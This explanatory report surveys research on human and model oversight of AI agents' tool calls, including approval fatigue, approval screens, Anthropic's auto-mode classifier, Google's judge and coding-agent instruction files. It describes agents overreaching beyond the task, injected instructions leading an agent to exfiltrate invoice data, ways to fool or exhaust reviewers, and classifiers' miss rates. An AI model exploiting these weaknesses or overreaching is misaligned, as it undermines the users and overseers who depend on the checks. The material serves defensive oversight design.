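Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and the reviewer approves 97% of the harmless ones. The overall approval rate is 96.9% if the reviewer catches every harmful request and 97.0% if they catch none. A company that wants to know *m* therefore has to measure it directly, as Anthropic did by planting a command. The retailer could occasionally add a fake refund request to its managers' queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many they approve.

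Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is better evidence that people engage more with some decisions than with others. But users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones.

The company's data from real sessions are consistent with its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work, and because a model graded the sessions.

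### What happens as requests pile up

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in their session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The decline among testers fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many routine requests.

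Each tester saw only one dangerous command, though, so these figures compare different people instead of showing how one person's responses changed over the day. Someone who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

Practitioners describe the same decline in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. A third of these said they had become less careful over time. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). People tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. One interviewee described skipping review when a delivery was due in three hours.

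Many users eventually turn off some or all approval requests. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some or all shell commands run without a prompt. A test of how well people review requests doesn't measure the harm from calls that run without review.

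For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents had damaged or leaked files or had a flaw that would allow it. Missing or poorly informed review by the user was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let actions run without asking, so no review took place, and in 31 the request gave too little information to judge. Some cases fall in both groups. The reports can't show how common such damage is, because people rarely post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

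A company that sends reviewers fewer requests should get more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that every request draws on. In the model, asking more often improves safety only up to a point, after which the reviewer is too tired to catch harmful requests. An attacker could exploit this by making an agent flood the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one. Both results come from a mathematical model and haven't been tested on people, but limiting how many approvals an agent can request per hour would be a simple precaution.

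### When users write their own rules

Letting people settle some decisions in advance is one way to reduce the number of approval requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, involving email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the actions were needed for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested.

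Yan divided the participants into three groups. One group decided on every action. In the second, a model let eight actions through and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. In the third, participants set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

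| Who decided | Participants | Requests per person | Overreach requests that people approved | Overreach blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who decided every time, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, so the groups were not formed entirely at random, but the result was similar without those later recruits.

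Participants' rules let few overreach actions run automatically. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came to them as requests, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, bringing the total that went ahead to 148.

Participants probably approved some of the actions because they welcomed them. All 31 who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and a real traveller might too. An action can go beyond the task without harming anyone. That explanation is less convincing for reading the user's private messages, which 17 of 23 participants approved, or for announcing publicly that the user was travelling, which 15 of 31 approved.

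The comparison between groups is also slightly unfair. People who strongly objected to an action could choose "never" and receive no requests for it, so those who did receive one may have been more relaxed about it. This can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the automatic blocks as refusals, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the group that could set rules, against 40% in the group that decided every time. Yan's experiment doesn't show what caused the rest, but perhaps writing a rule made people feel that the risky cases were already taken care of. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

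The middle option, "ask", only postpones the decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing the user needed, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose it. The choice was harder for spending, because "never" would also have blocked the airport ride that the user had requested. The retailer's 500-dollar limit avoids this problem because it is more specific than "spending money". The retailer's managers would see only the refunds above the limit.

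The experiment also suggests that asking people less often may not be enough for them to catch harmful calls. Participants who wrote rules received about 40% fewer requests than those who decided every time, and they approved a larger share of the actions that overreached. But 18 actions over a few minutes probably didn't cause much fatigue, and no real money or messages were involved.

Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, it could propose a rule allowing messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline instead of a considered preference. Yan's proposal partly addresses this concern because the user must confirm the new rule, but a tired user might confirm it without thinking. The software would do better to save these proposals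 for a quiet moment, and the retailer should let someone other than the busy manager approve them.

### Whether the request shows what will happen

A developer's browser game gives a rough idea of which harmful requests look harmless. Players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed a third of the threats on average, across about 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions.

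That average is weak evidence of how developers perform at work. About 34% of the commands were threats, the players knew to look for them, and the time pressure was artificial. Anyone could play, presumably more than once. The author also decided what counted as a threat and admits that some cases were debatable. For example, one command displayed a settings file in which some developers keep passwords and others don't.

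Comparisons between commands are more useful, because players met all of them under similar conditions:

| Type of command | Example | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | contacting an unfamiliar server | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

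Players missed `npm run analyze` most often, in 64.7% of cases. The command runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The history just above the request showed the script's text, but most players either didn't read it or didn't see the problem. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code.

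Players also refused harmless commands that looked alarming. They refused `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time, although it only deletes old build files. They seem to have judged many commands by their appearance. Telling people to be more suspicious can't fix this, because they would then refuse more legitimate work. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

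Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness in their reports of real damage, where some approval requests named a script without showing its contents. A long command that spells out every step may still be too complicated to read in the time people spend on it.

#### Four versions of the same approval screen

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers need to see. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing injected instructions and copies the raw invoice data into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

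In the experiment, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
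| Also the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and described the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. In the invoice case, the description was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would be sent to the auditor. The screen highlighted the log entries behind this description so that the reviewer could check them, and the reviewer decided whether the action broke the restriction.

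Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The estimated further gain from organising that information in the consequence display was about eight percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range runs from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. The display itself may therefore not have helped, though reviewers decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log.

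The raw counts suggest that the display might help in three cases. When the violation was visible in the request itself, such as a forbidden recipient, reviewers approved 7 of 40 harmful requests with the display and 10 of 40 with the log. When the violation was visible only in combination with earlier steps, they approved 22 of 80 with the display and 29 of 80 with the log. In long workflows of 12 steps, they approved 13 of 60 and 20 of 60. When the violation depended on a chain running through several steps, they approved 7 of 30 on either screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account. These groups are small and overlap, so the pattern needs further research before it can be treated as a finding.

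An approval screen that shows a manager "Refund $750.00 of $75.00" is already a simple consequence display. To expose a series of smaller payments, the screen could also show what the customer has received this month in refunds, credit and replacements.

#### Summaries that people trust too much

A clear summary can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps. A redesigned display made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong, possibly because it showed green checkmarks beside requirements, including some the system had confirmed by mistake. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log, but every statement their volunteers saw was correct.

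In use, software would have to work out those statements itself. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven, so a reviewer would have received no warning about them, and it reported too little evidence to decide on the other six. When the program blocked actions without a reviewer, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs of one agent, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues therefore suggest letting software block what it can recognise and sending people the cases where its evidence is incomplete.

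Attackers may also try to deceive the reviewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit people's trust in automation. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with 303 people, many participants were deceived through a compromised agent. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the user's work and easy ways to check a claim. These warnings would be less effective if they appeared on every refund, so the retailer should reserve them for cases such as a payment to a new account.

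### How rare harm is, and what people think is at stake

The experiments differ a great deal in how often a harmful request appeared:

| Study | Harmful or unwanted requests | Share of them approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | half | 55% |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| scalex.dev | about a third | about a third |
| Anthropic | one per session | 86% |

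People did worst by far where the harmful request was rarest. Rarity is a plausible cause, since someone who has seen only safe requests has little reason to expect a dangerous one. But the table can't establish this, because the participants, tasks and definitions of harm also differed. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend varying how often violations occur in future studies. Harmful requests are probably rarer still in most real work, so tests full of attacks may make human review look better than it is.

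Perceived stakes also affect how closely people check. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly a third said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Several interviewees relax when the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access.

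Their sense of risk is incomplete, though. Almost all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Read-only access stops an agent from deleting files, but it can still expose a password. Most respondents also said they would never let an agent see sensitive data, but people have trouble recognising such requests. In the game, they missed attempts to read password files three times as often as obviously destructive commands.

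Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval requests state whether the action can be undone. Among the damage reports for which Zhong and colleagues knew the outcome, 31% involved damage that was easy to repair, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 40% involved permanent loss. An agent that requests approval for all of these actions in the same way takes up the reviewer's attention with damage that a backup would fix.

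Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that puts this into practice. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user reviews them together at the end, so the user judges actual changes to files instead of guessing what a command will do. It interrupts only when the agent tries to access something sensitive. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. Emails and refunds are harder to withdraw once sent, but the retailer could hold large refunds and have a manager review them together twice a day, which would make customers wait a few hours longer.

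Whether people catch harmful calls may also depend on their role. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users of an agent have to pursue their own goal while checking each step the agent takes. Every refusal delays their own work. A refund manager who reviews other people's requests doesn't have that conflict and knows what an ordinary refund looks like, but may face a much longer queue. None of these experiments tested such professional reviewers, so we can't assume the 13.6% detection rate applies to them.

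### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the law classifies as high-risk, including many used in recruitment and credit scoring. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

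- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. There may be exceptions for police, migration and border control.

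These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

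The retailer's refund agent probably won't count as high-risk. For systems that do, Article 14 sets no minimum share of harmful actions that overseers must catch. A provider could still test its approval screen with planted harmful requests. If reviewers caught only around 13.6% of them, it would be hard to argue that people can oversee the system effectively.

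## Can a model take over the approvals?

Models have largely taken over approvals for routine calls in coding work. By default, Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in auto mode, where a classifier (a model that labels each call "allow" or "block") replaces the person clicking "approve". In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did, but it still lets some harmful calls through, often because it misjudges what the user agreed to.

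### How auto mode decides

Many calls never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs calls that can't change anything, such as file searches, without a check, and does the same for edits inside the project folder. It also applies narrow permissions the user has granted, such as permission to run a code formatter. It suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Most other calls go to the classifier, including web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of a subagent, a second agent that takes over part of the task.

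The check has two stages:

1. The classifier gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the call runs.
2. If the answer is "block", the classifier examines the same input again, this time reasoning step by step. Claude Code blocks the call only if this answer is also "block".

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier. It also removes the results of tool calls, where injected instructions usually arrive. The classifier can still detect that sending passwords to an unknown server has nothing to do with the user's request, even without the web page that prompted it. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

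Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It got worse at spotting overreach when the removed text was put back. It missed the least overreach when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier has more than 20 plain-language rules describing what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or running code from untrusted sources. Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent but look like a user's. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, then reviews the subagent's actions when the subagent reports back.

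After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, as in an automated script, it ends the run.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test set | Size | Error after stage 1 | Error after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
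| Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second stage removes most false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

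In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

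Even a 0.4% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct blocks. If one call in a thousand is harmful overreach, then out of 10,000 calls the classifier would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones. A coding agent can usually find another way after a mistaken block, but at a retailer, mistaken blocks would deny refunds to honest customers.

By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. In response, Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

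The classifier now also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. It should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks, so users who want that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic's August account has no new result for real overreach, so it's unclear how far the 17% has fallen.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August. It remained optional at first for Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider. By late November, it was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan and provider. Automated runs and organisations using Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval. Users and administrators can choose another default.

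### Google's rules in plain English

Google's semantic governance policies are closer to the retailer's problem than auto mode, which serves people who work with a coding agent. A company writes its rules in ordinary English, and a judge model applies them to each call. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule forbids automatic refunds above 75 dollars, so the judge rejects a refund for an 89-dollar order. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that the feature was still in preview in November 2026.

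A call goes through these steps:

1. The agent's model proposes a call, and a gateway intercepts the reply before it reaches the agent.
2. The gateway sends the proposed call, the company's rules and the conversation to the policy engine.
3. The judge model checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it obeys the rules.
4. If the call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a refusal, which normally includes the reason.

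Pogorelec describes Google's example of a finance agent whose one rule is to email unreleased results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions for the agent to delete some drafts, the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

Like Progent's task policies, the check on the user's request can't stop a customer who asks for a refund they aren't entitled to. Only the written rule can. Cedar is the better tool for a plain limit, because the judge's verdicts "may vary", according to a Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec. The judge also costs more to run. A sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* records 1,859 tokens, the units of text that models process, for one verdict on a refund. The retailer should save the judge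 for rules that can't be expressed as a check on a field, such as "refund only if the customer has described the damage".

The judge also needs the relevant facts, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, the company has to put that date in the agent's instructions. The engine doesn't check streamed replies, which a model sends piece by piece, so the company must turn streaming off. Like Cedar, the engine can only allow or deny, so the retailer needs something else to send a refund request to a manager for approval. Google recommends starting with a dry run, which is similar to AgentCore's log-only mode and would also let the retailer measure the judge's error rate on its own refunds.

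### Checking a procedure as well as a call

A gate that only checks tool calls can miss a skipped step. A phone company might require its agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and confirm that the change worked. The customer changes the setting on their own phone, so the agent can get the order wrong without making any tool call that the gate would check.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect judge with the power to block guarantees that an agent follows a procedure only if the judge runs before the agent acts at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. A gate on record-changing calls provides that guarantee only if every possible first departure is such a call.

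Their system, PolicyGuide, therefore runs a judge after every customer message. GPT-5.4 turns the company's policy into a flow chart beforehand, and the researchers checked the charts by hand. The judge finds the first unfinished step and tells the agent to complete it. It accepts facts only when a tool result confirms them, except for the customer's own choices, which the customer can simply state.

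The researchers tested it on τ²-bench with GPT-5.4 as both agent and judge. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts. The middle column shows runs in which the judge checked only calls that change records.

| Domain | No judge | Judge on record-changing calls | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
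| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% without a judge to 62% with PolicyGuide. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the order of steps matters most, and the retail gain could be chance. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, an agent that had the flow chart but no judge completed 32.5%, compared with 67.5% under PolicyGuide.

In another test, simulated customers lied to get forbidden changes to airline bookings. They succeeded in 8.7% of conversations with PolicyGuide (about 7 of 80) and 20% without it (about 16 of 80).

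PolicyGuide mainly advises the agent. It can't stop an agent that ignores its advice, and if the judge fails, the agent continues. It costs about 40 cents per conversation. Kang and colleagues write that PolicyGuide shouldn't be the only control on high-stakes actions.

JevAct, a gate described in *Think Before You Act* (2026), costs far less, at under a fifth of a cent per airline task for its judge. The judge is a decision model, which returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Ordinary code checks facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and the decision model checks the conversation, for example whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. An answer counts as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. When a call fails a check, the agent gets up to two chances to revise it. After that, the next proposal goes through unchecked, so JevAct, like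 PolicyGuide, is not a hard barrier.

All eight agents improved with JevAct on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three runs, for instance, rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. But JevAct also stops agents from giving up too early on these tasks, which may explain much of the gain, and the improvement vanished when a different model played the customer. On the airline tasks, four of six agents became more reliable and two became less reliable.

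The researchers also tried parts of the gate separately, in a single run of the 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Code checks only | 68% |
| Decision model only | 57% |
| Both | 72% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50% |

Adding the decision model gained only two tasks over the code alone, which is too few to show that the model helped. The retailer should probably write whatever it can as code before paying for a decision model.

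JevAct's questions also left a gap, because they covered the company's policy but not what the customer had asked for. In a sample of 101 wrong calls, 42 broke no rule that the questions checked, so better answers wouldn't have caught them.

### The case that people remain necessary

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that models can't reliably judge by themselves whether an action matches the user's wishes. User requests are often vague. For example, "fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may also change the database. Only the user knows some of the missing information, such as how much risk they will accept, so a more capable model can't supply it. An attacker who can deceive the agent may also be able to deceive the model that judges its actions, because both are language models. A direct instruction, such as "read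 only files in this folder", avoids these problems because software can enforce it without guessing.

They also appeal to what companies do. In April 2026 they surveyed 21 agent products, using public documentation:

| Control | Products |
|---|---|
| Users limit what the agent can reach | 16 |
| Users approve actions at runtime | 15 |
| Users write rules | 14 |
| Users label data as trusted or untrusted | 0 |
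| Software checks actions against the user's request ("intent anchoring") | 0 |

Wang, Li and Tian treat this as a natural experiment in which companies independently discovered that people are more reliable. This interpretation is the weakest part of their case. Companies may offer approval prompts because they are easy to build, and the paper itself describes current forms of human participation as broken.

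The survey's count of zero is also already out of date. Anthropic had published auto mode's design in March, including the check on what the user authorised, and Claude Code was one of the products surveyed. The survey may have left auto mode out because it was optional, or because it also relies on users' own rules. Since then, Anthropic has made auto mode the default, and Google's judge checks the user's request unless a company turns that off.

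The argument from missing information has held up better. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from misread consent, which fits this warning. Auto mode's design only partly answers the argument that judges can be deceived. Injected text in a tool result can't reach the classifier directly, but it can still influence the calls that the classifier has to judge.

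The best reply to Wang, Li and Tian is that people often fail to use what they know. The users in Anthropic's study could have refused the dangerous commands, but most didn't. A user may be the only one who knows what they want, but a hurried click on "approve" reveals little about it. People are probably more useful when asked about their intentions, such as "Did you mean the remote branches too?" Wang, Li and Tian suggest that a model look for such ambiguities and raise them before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task.

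### Willison's objection

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got past it. That miss rate may be tolerable if an agent rarely attempts anything dangerous, but not against an attacker who keeps trying.

He also doubts that Anthropic has solved prompt injection, and wants more independent confirmation. The test with no successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence for the classifier than it looks. Anthropic reports that without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If these were the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models themselves resisted nearly every attack and the classifier had almost nothing left to stop.

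The same test is better evidence for judges in general. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a comparable mode in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, so the current figure may differ.

Willison would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that it can't do serious harm even when someone misleads it. That protection doesn't depend on a judge's accuracy. If the refund agent can open only the current customer's records, it can't leak anyone else's. The agent still needs some data and tools to be useful, and a judge can help with the calls those limits still allow.

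### Predicting what the user would say

A model could predict whether this particular user would approve a call, rather than judge whether the call is safe. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, such as passport details for booking a flight. They then gave a language model some of each person's answers, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly, and had it predict the rest.

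The model was right 85.1% of the time, and it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. For new users with no history, accuracy was 66.9%. A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 69%, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests. A few earlier answers raised the model's accuracy to 77.7%.

The test was also easier than real use because it included only the requests that participants had answered with "always" or "never", not those where they wanted the assistant to ask again. It covered only data sharing, and predicting whether someone would approve a payment or a deletion may be harder.

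A model that perfectly predicts a person's approvals can still repeat their bad decisions. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time. A model trained on a busy refund manager's approvals would likewise learn the manager's mistakes. It could help set defaults for low-risk choices, but it shouldn't replace a limit on payments.

Wu and colleagues suggest returning uncertain cases to the user. When their model decided only the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user still had to answer 74% of requests.

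### Fixed rules, a judge and a person

Claude Code's settings combine all three. Anthropic describes this order:

1. Fixed deny rules run first. An administrator can set them for a whole company, and neither the user nor the classifier can override them.
2. Fixed ask rules always bring up a prompt, for example before Claude sends code to a shared repository.
3. The classifier reviews most of what remains. Some of its rules are absolute, while others give way if the user specifically requests the action. "Force-push this branch" counts as such a request, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.
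4. A person takes over after repeated blocks.

If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.

Companies should put firm limits in the fixed deny rules, because the classifier's rules are written in prose and an exception added by one developer can override some of the company's rules. The simplest fixed ask rules match only how a command begins, so they may miss the same action written another way. Where this matters, Anthropic recommends a separate program that inspects the whole command.

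The retailer could use a similar arrangement:

| Refund | Decision |
|---|---|
| More than $1,000 | A fixed rule denies it |
| More than $500, up to $1,000 | A manager decides |
| Up to $500, and the judge finds no problem | The refund runs |
| Up to $500, but the judge objects or is unsure | A manager decides |

The judge can hold back a refund that the fixed rules allow, but it can't release one that the rules deny or that needs a manager's approval. A mistaken "allow" therefore costs at most 500 dollars per call, and a rule on the running total can limit the loss from repeated mistakes.

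This works only if the managers' queue stays short. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, like auto mode's on coding work, a retailer that handles 1,000 small refunds a day would mistakenly send its managers about four legitimate ones. With a judge as cautious as Wu and colleagues' at its strictest setting, it would send them about 740.

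## How are agents that write code in repositories governed?

Companies put AI agents' code changes through much the same checks that software teams have long used for each other's changes. A growing share of code depends on these checks. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it.

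Suppose the retailer's refund function limits each refund to 500 dollars but ignores earlier refunds on the same order, so two refunds of 375 dollars both go through. A developer asks a coding agent to count earlier refunds toward the limit, and the agent writes this:

```python
def may_refund(order, amount_usd):
    already_refunded = sum(r.amount_usd for r in order.refunds)
    return already_refunded + amount_usd <= 500
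```

Eight controls can apply between the developer's request and the first customer this code affects. Software enforces some of them, while others are instructions that work only if the model follows them.

| Control | Example at the retailer | Does software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | "Never edit the payment settings" | No, the model can ignore it |
| Command permissions and hooks | Block commands that delete files | Yes, for calls that pass through them |
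| Sandbox | No network route to the payment system | Yes, while the sandbox is running |
| Separate branch | The agent can't write to the main code | Yes, if its credentials lack that permission |
| Tests and security scans | Try several refunds on one order | Only if a failure blocks the merge |
| Human review | A payments developer reads the change | Only if the merge requires an approval |
| Branch protection | No merge until tests and review are complete | Yes, except for people who may bypass it |
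| Deployment approval | A release manager starts the release | Yes, if there is no other way to deploy |

### Instruction files

An instruction file contains guidance for coding agents, such as how to run the tests or which files to leave alone. OpenAI's Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The tool adds the text to the model's context along with the code and the task. The model may therefore fail to follow a line such as "never edit the payment settings", just as it may fail to follow a refund limit in a prompt.

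Kainan and Hershman point out that if a session never loads the instruction file, the agent still produces a commit (a saved set of changes), and nothing in the commit shows that the instructions were missing.

These files steer agents that can edit code and run commands, yet many teams seem to manage them loosely. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories in June 2026 and found 6,145 agent configuration files:

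- About 10.1% were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository, after an adjustment for forks, which are deliberate copies of a whole repository. Of the matching pairs, 75.5% belonged to different organisations.
- Some 58% had a single commit, so nobody had revised them since adding them.
- Fewer than 1% declared limits on what the agent may do, compared with 33% of the workflow files for GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service.
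- About 3.18% contained text that matched a pattern for credentials.

The finding about duplicates is the most certain, because checking whether two files match exactly takes no judgment. Copying a good template does no harm by itself, but if someone later finds a dangerous line in the original, the owners of the copies may never hear about it.

The other figures are harder to interpret. Many agent files are new and have had little time to change. After adjusting for age, Madatha still found fewer revisions than for workflow files in the same repositories (0.4 a month compared with 0.6), but short files may need fewer revisions. The count of declared limits relies on a parser that Madatha calls fragile, with only 31 true positives, and teams can set permissions outside these files. Public repositories also include many hobby projects, so companies may do better.

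Madatha's remedy is a program called Rel(AI)Build, which treats agent definitions like other software that a company installs. It records a hash of each approved definition, checks the hash at installation, and converts one definition into the formats of seven coding tools. A matching hash establishes that the agent received the approved instructions, but not whether it followed them. In tests with planted violations, each mechanism worked as specified, but Madatha hasn't yet tested the program with developers.

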